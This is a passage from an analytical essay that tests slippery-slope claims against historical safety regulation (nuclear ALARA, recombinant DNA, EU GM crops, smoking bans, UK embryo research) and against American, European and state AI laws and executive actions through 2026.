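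One of the rules started out very mild in 1970, when the regulator told nuclear plants to keep their radioactive releases as low as practicable. The wording soon became "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and in 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made this a formal duty for everyone it licensed.

Under ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), a plant that meets the legal dose limit must still try to go lower. The limit for the public is 100 millirem a year, while the average American receives about 620 from all sources, including medical scans. The principle rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation increases the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. On this model, every reduction does some good, so the word "reasonably" is the only limit on how far an operator must go. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public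 health?* (Pappas, 2026), health physicist Emily Caffrey says that in practice people "drove doses as low as possible" and "the 'reasonable' part got lost".

This is close to the slide that Rizzo and Whitman expect from vague words. Each plant that reduces its doses shows that a lower dose is achievable, so other operators can then be required to match it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, disagrees that the principle itself is at fault. He says in McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, that ALARA allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it.

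*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors licensed to operate after the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell. This suggests that reactors don't have to become more expensive, but the study doesn't calculate how much of the American increase came from tighter rules.

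The study also uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticized this in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, and also accused the study of cherry-picking its data. Interest matters here because a rule that changes halfway through construction does much of its damage through delay. Suppose a company spends $5 billion evenly over the construction period and borrows at 10%. At the end, it owes about $6.4 billion if the plant takes five years and about $8.4 billion if it takes ten, though the overnight cost is $5 billion in both cases.

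Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, broke down the increase in nuclear construction costs. "Soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety requirements seem to explain about 30% of it. According to MIT News, safety rules were only one of many causes, and later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, the opposite of what happens in most industries.

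The 30% figure is probably too low, because some of the extra supervision was a response to safety rules. The Cato Institute notes that in the worst cases companies had to rebuild parts of a plant to meet standards that had changed since construction began. But it also says that the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of bad management, and that some rules came from experience. In 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room full of cables.

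No federal law banned new nuclear reactors, but the outcome looks a lot like a ban. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation, according to President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025).

Regulation was only one reason for the decline in American reactor building. Orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. Electricity companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the accident, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and the costs of those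 plants soared. With steadier rules, companies would probably have finished them sooner and more cheaply, and perhaps ordered more in the 1990s, but the boom of the early 1970s would probably have ended anyway. The industry probably could not have existed without the 1954 licences, since the alternative was the government's monopoly.

California went further in 1976, when it forbade new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Fifty years later the United States still has no permanent disposal site, so the ban remains in force, and electricity companies cannot meet its condition themselves.

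Trump's 2025 order tried to reverse the trend. It told the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months, to reconsider ALARA and the model behind it, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised its first major change to the reactor rules under the order. Companies can now support an application with results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already tested, though they must explain any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). Eight days later the NRC adopted faster hearings for disputed licences. In November it issued a rule that narrows the work of its independent safety committee to issues that are new or important for safety, and the rule will take effect unless it attracts serious objections (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee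 Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also proposed to drop ALARA. Plants would not have to reduce a public dose below 25 millirem a year. Between 25 and 100 they could weigh the costs and benefits of a reduction, and anything above 100 would remain illegal. The NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* estimates that this would save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to power plants, each reactor would save about $100,000 a year, a tiny amount when a plant can cost more than $30 billion. The estimate excludes benefits the NRC couldn't quantify, such as faster design of new reactors, but it makes ALARA an unlikely explanation for most of the cost.

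The added danger to the public would be small too. By the NRC's figures, 100 millirem a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%, so 25 millirem would add about 0.09 percentage points. Workers could face a larger increase in risk because their limit is 5,000 millirem a year, well above the average of 2,000 that an international commission recommends. McDermott reports that the NRC once decided not to adopt the lower figure because workers' actual doses were already below it. ALARA helped keep doses that low, so removing it weakens the case for keeping the 5,000-millirem limit.

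After half a century of tightening, the rules seem to have loosened because the government wanted much more electricity, partly for AI data centres. Earlier reviews of the rules had not loosened them. The change did not come from a scientific discovery that radiation was safer. Trump's order called the linear no-threshold model flawed, but the NRC kept it for lack of an agreed replacement.

### Recombinant DNA

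In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other used DNA from viruses that might cause cancer. The pause was voluntary, and researchers generally kept to it.

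About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They recommended matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this recommendation into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment and a short list of forbidden experiments. The guidelines were binding only for federally funded researchers, but companies mostly followed them too.

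At this point a slide toward a ban looked quite likely. Within weeks the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It lifted the halt after seven months, when a panel of residents recommended allowing the work under the federal guidelines with a few additions. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but Congress passed none of them.

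The NIH relaxed its guidelines because experiments suggested that the risks were lower than feared. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a virus that infects mice into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, though the virus alone did so easily. Other work indicated that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. It could act quickly because the rules were guidelines rather than a statute, and because the experts advising it wanted to do the research.

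The rules did slow some people down. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed the strictest containment to copy the human insulin gene, so in 1978 it flew to a military laboratory in England that had it, but the team copied a rat gene by mistake. Genentech, founded two months before the guidelines came out, avoided the containment requirement by building the gene from chemicals, which the strictest rules didn't cover. Its insulin reached American patients in 1982. In 2009 the drug company Roche paid about $47 billion for the 44% of Genentech it didn't already own.

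Without the pause, the experiments would probably have done no harm, since nobody has traced an outbreak to this kind of research. But biologists might well have fared worse politically. Cambridge's residents had a set of precautions to approve, and without those precautions the council might have kept its halt in place. Regulators were slower to relax the rules for releasing engineered organisms outdoors. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, but a lawsuit delayed the test until 1987.

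### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

European regulation of genetically modified organisms began with a rule much like the one Tegmark wants for AI. From 1990, a company needed approval for each organism before releasing or selling it. The rule worked as a licensing system, and by 1998 officials had granted more than a dozen approvals, including one for MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide.

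The EU approved no new modified crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The law hadn't changed and companies could still apply, but officials made no decisions, as with the American sunscreens. The number of field trials fell by about three-quarters within a few years.

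After the EU passed the labelling rules, the European Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving a sweetcorn for import. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the EU had run a de facto moratorium and caused undue delay.

The halt never really ended for growers. The EU has approved dozens of modified crops for import, mostly as animal feed, but MON 810 is the only one that farmers grow, mainly in Spain and Portugal. An American company applied in 2001 to sell another insect-resistant maize for planting, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. Since 2015 member states have been able to forbid cultivation without showing any danger to health or the environment, and more than half have done so.

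Evidence had much less effect here than on recombinant DNA. In 2010 the Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded research and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. Biologists had persuaded an agency that they advised, whereas crop companies had to persuade national governments whose voters saw little benefit in the product and distrusted official assurances. The British government had admitted in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe, and the first shipments of modified soya arrived later that year.

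The law also came to cover a technique that didn't exist when lawmakers wrote it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that crops made by gene editing, which can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA, fall under the same law. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat most plants with small edits like conventional ones if breeders could have produced the same changes. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would stay under the strict rules. At the start of 2026 the agreement still needed formal approval from both, and the new rules would apply only two years after becoming law.

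This history is the best evidence of the five for Ball's fear of what politics will do to an approval body, but some of the bans would probably have happened without the 1990 rule. Denmark had restricted releases in 1986, and Austria and Luxembourg banned an approved maize in 1997 despite the EU's decision. The EU procedure also let a few governments stop approvals for all of them. Without it, farmers in Spain and perhaps Britain would probably have planted several more crops, while much of the continent would have refused them anyway.

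### Smoking in Princeton

In 1993, an official of the Princeton health commission in Volokh's example denied that a limit on cigarette machines would lead to a ban on smoking in all public places. The commission passed that ban in 2000, but a New Jersey judge struck it down later that year because state law didn't let a town impose such a broad ban. Smoking stayed legal in Princeton's bars until 2006, when a state law banned it in almost all indoor workplaces and public places except casino floors.

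The rule on cigarette machines probably had very little to do with the smoking bans. Reason (1991) reports that San Luis Obispo, in California, banned smoking in businesses in 1990, three years before the Princeton official spoke, and that Congress had banned it on domestic flights. New York City restricted cigarette machines in October 1990. So the two policies were spreading at the same time, and towns did not need to adopt the milder one first.

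A better explanation is that both had the same causes. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency classified secondhand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, which gave non-smokers a reason to object to smoking in bars. Smokers were also losing political strength as their share of American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 25% in 1993 and little more than a tenth by the early 2020s. This resembles Volokh's example of gun owners becoming too few to defeat a ban, except that health warnings and taxes reduced the number of smokers far more than removing cigarette machines did.

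In 2011 Gallup found for the first time that most Americans wanted smoking to be illegal in all public places. Even among Irish smokers, support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% before Ireland's 2004 ban to 46% afterwards, according to surveys by Geoffrey Fong and colleagues. A bar owner who hated the idea of smoking bans in 1993 would still have been right to expect more rules. But the presentism objection applies here, since many people who once opposed such bans came to be glad of them.

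Cigarette rules may keep tightening, but they can also be loosened. In 2022 New Zealand passed a law that would have forbidden anyone born after 2008 from ever buying cigarettes. A new government repealed it in 2024, before the ban took effect.

### Embryo research in Britain

In embryo research, unlike in the other cases, the people who warned of a slippery slope mostly wanted a ban. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, some feared that scientists allowed to study a days-old embryo would soon want to study older ones. In 1984, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed limiting research to the first 14 days. At around that age a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and breaking it is a crime.

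Britain could easily have banned embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval, by 238 votes to 66, to a bill that would have outlawed it, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research under a 14-day limit and a licensing authority. Many members probably voted in favour because Warnock's limit let them support some research without supporting all of it. Germany, which had no such compromise, banned research on embryos in the same year.

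The 14-day limit on growing human embryos has held for more than 35 years, but it was untested for most of that time because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to relax it soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of forbidden research. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's licensing authority has since backed the same limit.

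Supporters of a 28-day limit on embryo research argue that many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, which doctors can hardly study now. Opponents answer that if the limit moves as soon as scientists can reach it, it was never a limit. Both arguments have some force. The 14-day limit lasted because it was simple and had a reason behind it, but also because scientists could not yet reach it, so it did not restrict anyone's work. A round number in an AI law, such as 10^26 FLOP, affects companies from the start because they can already exceed it.

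Britain kept the 14-day limit on embryo research but loosened other parts of the law. The 1990 act allowed research mainly into fertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. Parliament added serious diseases in general in 2001, and in 2008 it allowed some embryos that combine human and animal material. So the opponents of embryo research were partly right that the law would loosen over time.

### Do rules usually tighten?

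Five chosen cases can't show how often limited rules become bans. An author could have made bans look common by picking cases like the Texas clinic rules, or rare by picking cases like the FDA's reclassified devices and the postponed car emission standards. Even a random sample of five would be far too small. If none of the five rules had led to a ban, the true rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 randomly chosen cases with no bans.

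Nobody seems to have studied how often limited safety rules grow into bans. Such a study would need a list of rules that were limited when governments adopted them, including the many now forgotten, and an agreed definition of a ban. James Hammitt and colleagues came closest in 2005, when they drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000 and scored whether America or Europe regulated each one more strictly between 1970 and 2004. They found only a slight shift towards greater strictness in Europe. But their scores are relative, so they would show no change if both places had tightened their rules equally.

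There is better evidence on whether rules accumulate. Researchers at the Mercatus Center count words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the US Code of Federal Regulations. The total rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to more than a million by the mid-2010s. This measure is crude because it counts a requirement that costs a company nothing the same as one that forces it to close. Longer rules are also sometimes more lenient because they contain more exceptions.

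In *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (2019), Christian Adam and colleagues counted environmental and social policies in more than 20 rich democracies from 1976 to 2005. They found that governments added far more measures than they removed. They attribute this partly to the pressure on politicians to respond to voters' demands, which is easier to do by adding a measure than by repealing one.

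Other kinds of rules have loosened over time. Since the 1970s, most rich countries have relaxed their controls on prices and entry in industries such as airlines, telephones and electricity. *On the Road to Permissiveness?* (2015), edited by Christoph Knill and colleagues, traces European laws on subjects such as abortion, homosexuality and pornography over half a century and finds that most became more liberal, though not steadily or everywhere.

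Safety rules for new technology resemble environmental policy more than rules on airline fares, so without other information, we should expect a new safety rule to grow. But rules can grow without becoming bans. American law has far more rules about cars, aircraft and medicines than it did in 1970, and people can still buy all three. The more realistic danger is what nuclear companies faced in the 1970s, when each new requirement had a plausible reason but nobody was responsible for their combined cost.

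## What has followed from AI safety rules so far?

AI rules are much newer than those for reactors or crops, but critics have been predicting how they would grow since at least 2023, and enough has happened to check some of those predictions.

### What critics predicted

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He was writing about limits on what content AI may produce, not safety tests. He accepted that every country forbids some content, such as child pornography. But he expected any system for restricting even terrible content to encourage government agencies and pressure groups to demand ever more censorship, as he thought they had with social media.

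The word "inevitability" was too strong even for social media, where Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on offensive speech in January 2025. The American laws on frontier AI passed since the essay deal with mass deaths and large-scale damage, not opinions. In July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies not to buy "woke" AI. This was the most prominent American demand about chatbots' opinions, and it did not grow out of a safety rule.

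Andreessen made another prediction that is easier to check. He compared campaigners for AI rules to the Baptists who sincerely wanted Prohibition, and AI companies' chief executives to the bootleggers who profited from it. On this view, large developers want regulation because it keeps out competitors, so they should have welcomed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks. But *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Anthropic gave it measured support after asking for changes. The prediction looks better in 2026, now that OpenAI's leaders want the top laboratories to agree on shared limits.

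SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut down any model they controlled. An early version let a new state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, a16z (2024) called the threshold "arbitrary and shifting" and objected that nothing in the bill limited how the agency could change it. The firm said it was a "virtual certainty" that the law would soon cover many startups.

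The worry about startups was exaggerated. The firm said that at least three existing models already exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but in the bill that threshold applied to adapting a covered model, not to training a new one. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, had pointed out a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached 10^26. The agency also could not change the $100 million minimum set in the bill's text, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). Even if officials had cut the compute threshold to almost nothing, the law would not have covered a new model that cost $20 million to train.

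The firm had a better point about adapted models, which had no minimum cost until the amendments later that August. The same amendments dropped the proposed agency and gave its power over the compute threshold to an existing agency.

A power to change a threshold can also be used to loosen a rule. The firm's own example was the American export controls of the 1990s, which set limits on computing speed that any modern smartphone would exceed. In 1999 the limits covered Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, and Apple boasted about it in an advertisement. But the government raised the limits several times, so desktop computers did not stay restricted for long. Wiener defended the power to change the threshold in SB 1047 as a way to adapt the rule as people learned more about the risks.

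His main reply was that the bill required no licence and banned no model, whatever its size. It legally required safety tests that the largest laboratories had already promised to run. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Supporters made predictions too. Anthropic expected a potential for serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. About 20 months later it announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the government took action. The forecast has therefore held up fairly well, though Anthropic built the model itself.

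In May 2026 the White House was considering a review of new models before their release. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warned that this would become a "permission-slip" system, and cited China as the precedent. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public AI services. By Loesel's account, officials then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned registration into licensing.

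In China, a mild rule did become a strict one. But China is a weaker guide to what would happen in America, because its government censored the internet long before it registered algorithms and would surely have censored chatbots anyway. Licensing also hasn't stopped innovation in China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still develop frontier models.

### The voluntary order and the withdrawn models

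| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May | Politico publishes a draft order that would give the government 90 days to review new models |
| 2 June | Trump signs a version with a review of up to 30 days |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and the public loses access |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
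| 1 July | Anthropic's models return |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad release |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework but does not publish it |

The rule became milder before Trump signed it. Newsday reports that he postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he worried the policy could weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land reports that the cut from 90 days to 30 followed industry objections.

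The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mainly concerns hacking. It tells officials to develop secret tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and may work with it to choose those partners. Another clause states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

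Ten days later the government forced two models off the market. Ball called the result de facto licensing. He had predicted it when Trump signed the order, as he recalled in his June post for the Foundation for American Innovation. People with very different politics reached the same view. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Adam Thierer, a libertarian, called the vetting "not voluntary at all" in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

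"Licensing" is a fair description, but it leaves open whether the order caused the withdrawals. A slippery-slope argument depends on how much the order raised the chance of the withdrawals, and it probably didn't raise it much.

The Commerce Department's power to control exports comes from older laws, and the order didn't expand it. One clause left every agency's existing powers unchanged. The timing also suggests that the order didn't cause the withdrawals. Officials had 60 days to design the tests and the voluntary framework, and the framework wasn't ready until August, so testing under the order can't have led the government to withdraw models. Anthropic and OpenAI had been letting a different federal office test their models before release since 2024, and that arrangement led to no withdrawals for nearly two years.

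The government also had other reasons to act. Mythos's hacking abilities had alarmed officials since April, and these fears probably led to both the order and the withdrawals, much as fears about secondhand smoke led to both kinds of smoking rule in Princeton. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Thierer thought the administration's priorities had shifted towards "taking down Anthropic". If that's right, officials would have looked for a way to hurt the company whether or not Trump had signed the order.

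The order probably had more influence on how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The company showed the government its plans in advance and told it which partners would have early access, which is close to the procedure in the order. But OpenAI also had a strong reason to follow that procedure, because it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models to export controls.

Loesel's alternative makes it even harder to blame the order. He wanted laboratories to share new models voluntarily with the government a few weeks before release, with no new law. The signed order was fairly similar, and it didn't protect anyone. A government that already has the power to withdraw a model can use it whether testing is compulsory, voluntary or absent. Anyone who fears such withdrawals has more reason to limit the export power than to stop the tests.

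Neither restriction became a ban. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the wider public 12 days after its limited launch. If a new frontier model earns an extra $1 billion a month, as in the earlier example, these delays would have cost about $600 million and $400 million. Companies can survive such losses, but investors may worry more that no developer can predict the next delay.

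In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. A developer also can't easily challenge a decision in court, because the order gives no one rights they can enforce against the government. Four days before the withdrawals, Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised it for bypassing ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

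The Center for American Progress says this secrecy could in theory let the government name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner, with early access to the best models before an election, and leave out the Democratic National Committee. But the think tank wants the government to keep some power over dangerous models, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to pass a law that lets the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review. This would make the licensing official, but it would also give developers the published conditions and right of appeal they lacked in June.

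### From SB 1047 to audits in Illinois

State laws have moved in both directions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it too strict, because it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

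Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, despite Newsom's complaint about judging models by their size, but dropped the duty to take reasonable care and the yearly audits.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, required large developers to put "appropriate" safeguards in place against disasters, required independent auditors to check compliance, and let the state sue for $10 million to $30 million (Salib, 2025, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The fine for a first violation fell to at most $1 million.

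| Law | Main duties | Outside audits | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Take reasonable care, publish a safety plan | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE, first version | Use appropriate safeguards, publish a safety plan | Yes | Replaced before it took effect |
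| New York RAISE, final version | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Yes, from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois then brought the audits back with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that legislators based much of the law on those in California and New York. The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. California legislators had considered starting SB 1047's audits in the same year, according to a State Assembly analysis. So the companies that defeated SB 1047 may have escaped audits only briefly.

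SB 53 is a clear example of a limited rule that led to a stricter one. It probably made SB 315 more likely, because Illinois legislators could copy a tested text and add one new duty. They could also point out that companies were already obeying most of it elsewhere. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer can hardly avoid these laws by leaving one state.

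The audits are still far from a ban. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they check whether a company has kept to its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass easily, and a company that failed could still sell its models while it argued with the state or paid a fine. To turn the audits into a ban, legislators would have to write the standards themselves, forbid the release of any model that didn't meet them, and make them impossible to meet. None of the three states has taken any of these steps.

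SB 315 also addresses a16z's concern about startups. Like the other two laws, it puts its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. The campaign against SB 1047 therefore delayed regulation but also led to better drafting, and the later laws omit the clause that a16z attacked most convincingly.

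Supporters of these laws say openly that they want more. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that does AI research without people. Ball sat on the report's advisory group. He may not agree with all of it, but his involvement makes it hard to describe the project as an attempt to ban AI.

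Salib predicted part of this pattern in June 2025. Critics feared that the states would pass incompatible laws, and he replied that once one state had a good law, the others might copy it. New York and Illinois largely did. But he also thought that no federal action on AI safety was coming soon, and Trump signed his order within a year. Salib had relied on the administration's statements, which in early 2025 were hostile to any such rule. The administration's position changed when a model with alarming abilities appeared, not because one law had led to another.

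### The White House accord

The federal government moved towards audits as well. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

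If the companies keep to this timetable, federal audits will begin a year before those in Illinois. The accord went from general promises to dates in about two months, which is fast for any government. It's too early to know what the auditors will examine or what will happen to a company that fails. The promises are voluntary, but after June a company might reasonably doubt that it could refuse.

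The standards due in January matter more than the auditors. If the standards are clear and public, developers will know what the government expects, which Ball complained in June was unclear. If they are vague, officials could do what he feared and use them as an excuse to press a company about something unrelated to safety.

### Rules that loosened in Europe and Colorado

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the broadest set of AI rules in any democracy. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most of these systems, and until August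 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

The delay did not apply to the most capable general models. Their developers have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. The same package that loosened the rules for many ordinary products also banned AI that makes fake sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban extends the law, but probably few critics of AI regulation would want to reverse it.

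The AI Act also presumes that a general model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it lets the Commission change that threshold, which is the feature a16z opposed in California. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. Europe is therefore a better place than California to watch for the slide that the firm predicted, though companies in Europe have mostly pushed for lighter rules.

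In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, according to Pillsbury. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one, mainly about telling people when software has helped make a decision about them. The new law takes effect in January 2027.

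Lawmakers loosened both laws before their main duties took effect. Companies objected most strongly as the deadlines approached, when they had to start spending money, and the people who would benefit from the rules had not yet organized to defend them. This suggests that a rule is easiest to weaken after it passes but before it takes effect. SB 53 is already in force, and as of early December 2026 the New York and Illinois laws were less than a month from taking effect.

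The federal government may loosen the state rules for everyone. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Depending on its terms, the draft could offer the kind of trade Ball and Rozenshtein wanted or remove the state rules with little in return.

### Tegmark's plan to start with children

Some supporters of stricter AI rules plan to use early rules as precedents for later ones. Tegmark described such a plan to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said he would "start rather politically with child safety", because it was popular and "winnable". Companies would have to show that their chatbots didn't greatly increase the risk of suicide among children. "Once this precedent is set", he said, governments could add national security standards, such as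 bans on selling systems that can teach terrorists to make bioweapons or releasing systems that could overthrow the government.

This is a strong example of the deliberate slippery slope Volokh describes. The first rule, on child safety, would win over people who have no opinion on bioweapons, and it would establish the principle that AI companies must prove their products safe before selling them. Legislators who support the rule but reject that principle should consider that Tegmark expects their vote to establish it.

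But the plan is to extend safety standards, not to ban AI. Each standard Tegmark listed addresses a particular harm, such as driving children to suicide or overthrowing governments. Most AI products, including translation apps, could meet all of them. The standard about overthrowing governments might keep a superintelligence off the market for many years, since nobody can yet show that one would be safe. Tegmark wants that result and says so in public. He also campaigns separately for a prohibition on superintelligence, so he isn't using child safety to hide his aim.

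California acted in the opposite order from Tegmark's plan. Newsom signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, two weeks before he signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. SB 53 therefore passed without the precedent that Tegmark wanted to set. His plan may still work elsewhere, but the evidence so far suggests that legislators will consider extreme risks on their merits.

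### Sacks's case for liability

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. He was among those who objected to the 90-day review in the draft order. In September, when the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, he told them to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the two companies are the frontier, so they can stop building superintelligence whenever they like. He said they don't need an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel" and shouldn't ask for an approval process that replaces product liability. He thinks lawsuits and customers already discipline them.

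Sacks is right to be suspicious of companies that ask for rules which would also bind their competitors. But if each company acts by itself, as he advises, one that slows down loses customers to the others. If competitors agree to slow down together, they may break the antitrust law he wants to leave unchanged. A narrow exemption for safety agreements, with a government observer present, would deal with this better than his advice.

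An approval process also doesn't have to replace liability, though in American law it sometimes does. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients usually can't sue the maker of a medical device over an unsafe design if the device has passed the FDA's full approval process. A year later it allowed a patient to sue a drug maker even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress could copy the rule for drugs in a law for AI, and a developer would then have to satisfy the regulator and still pay for harm the regulator missed.

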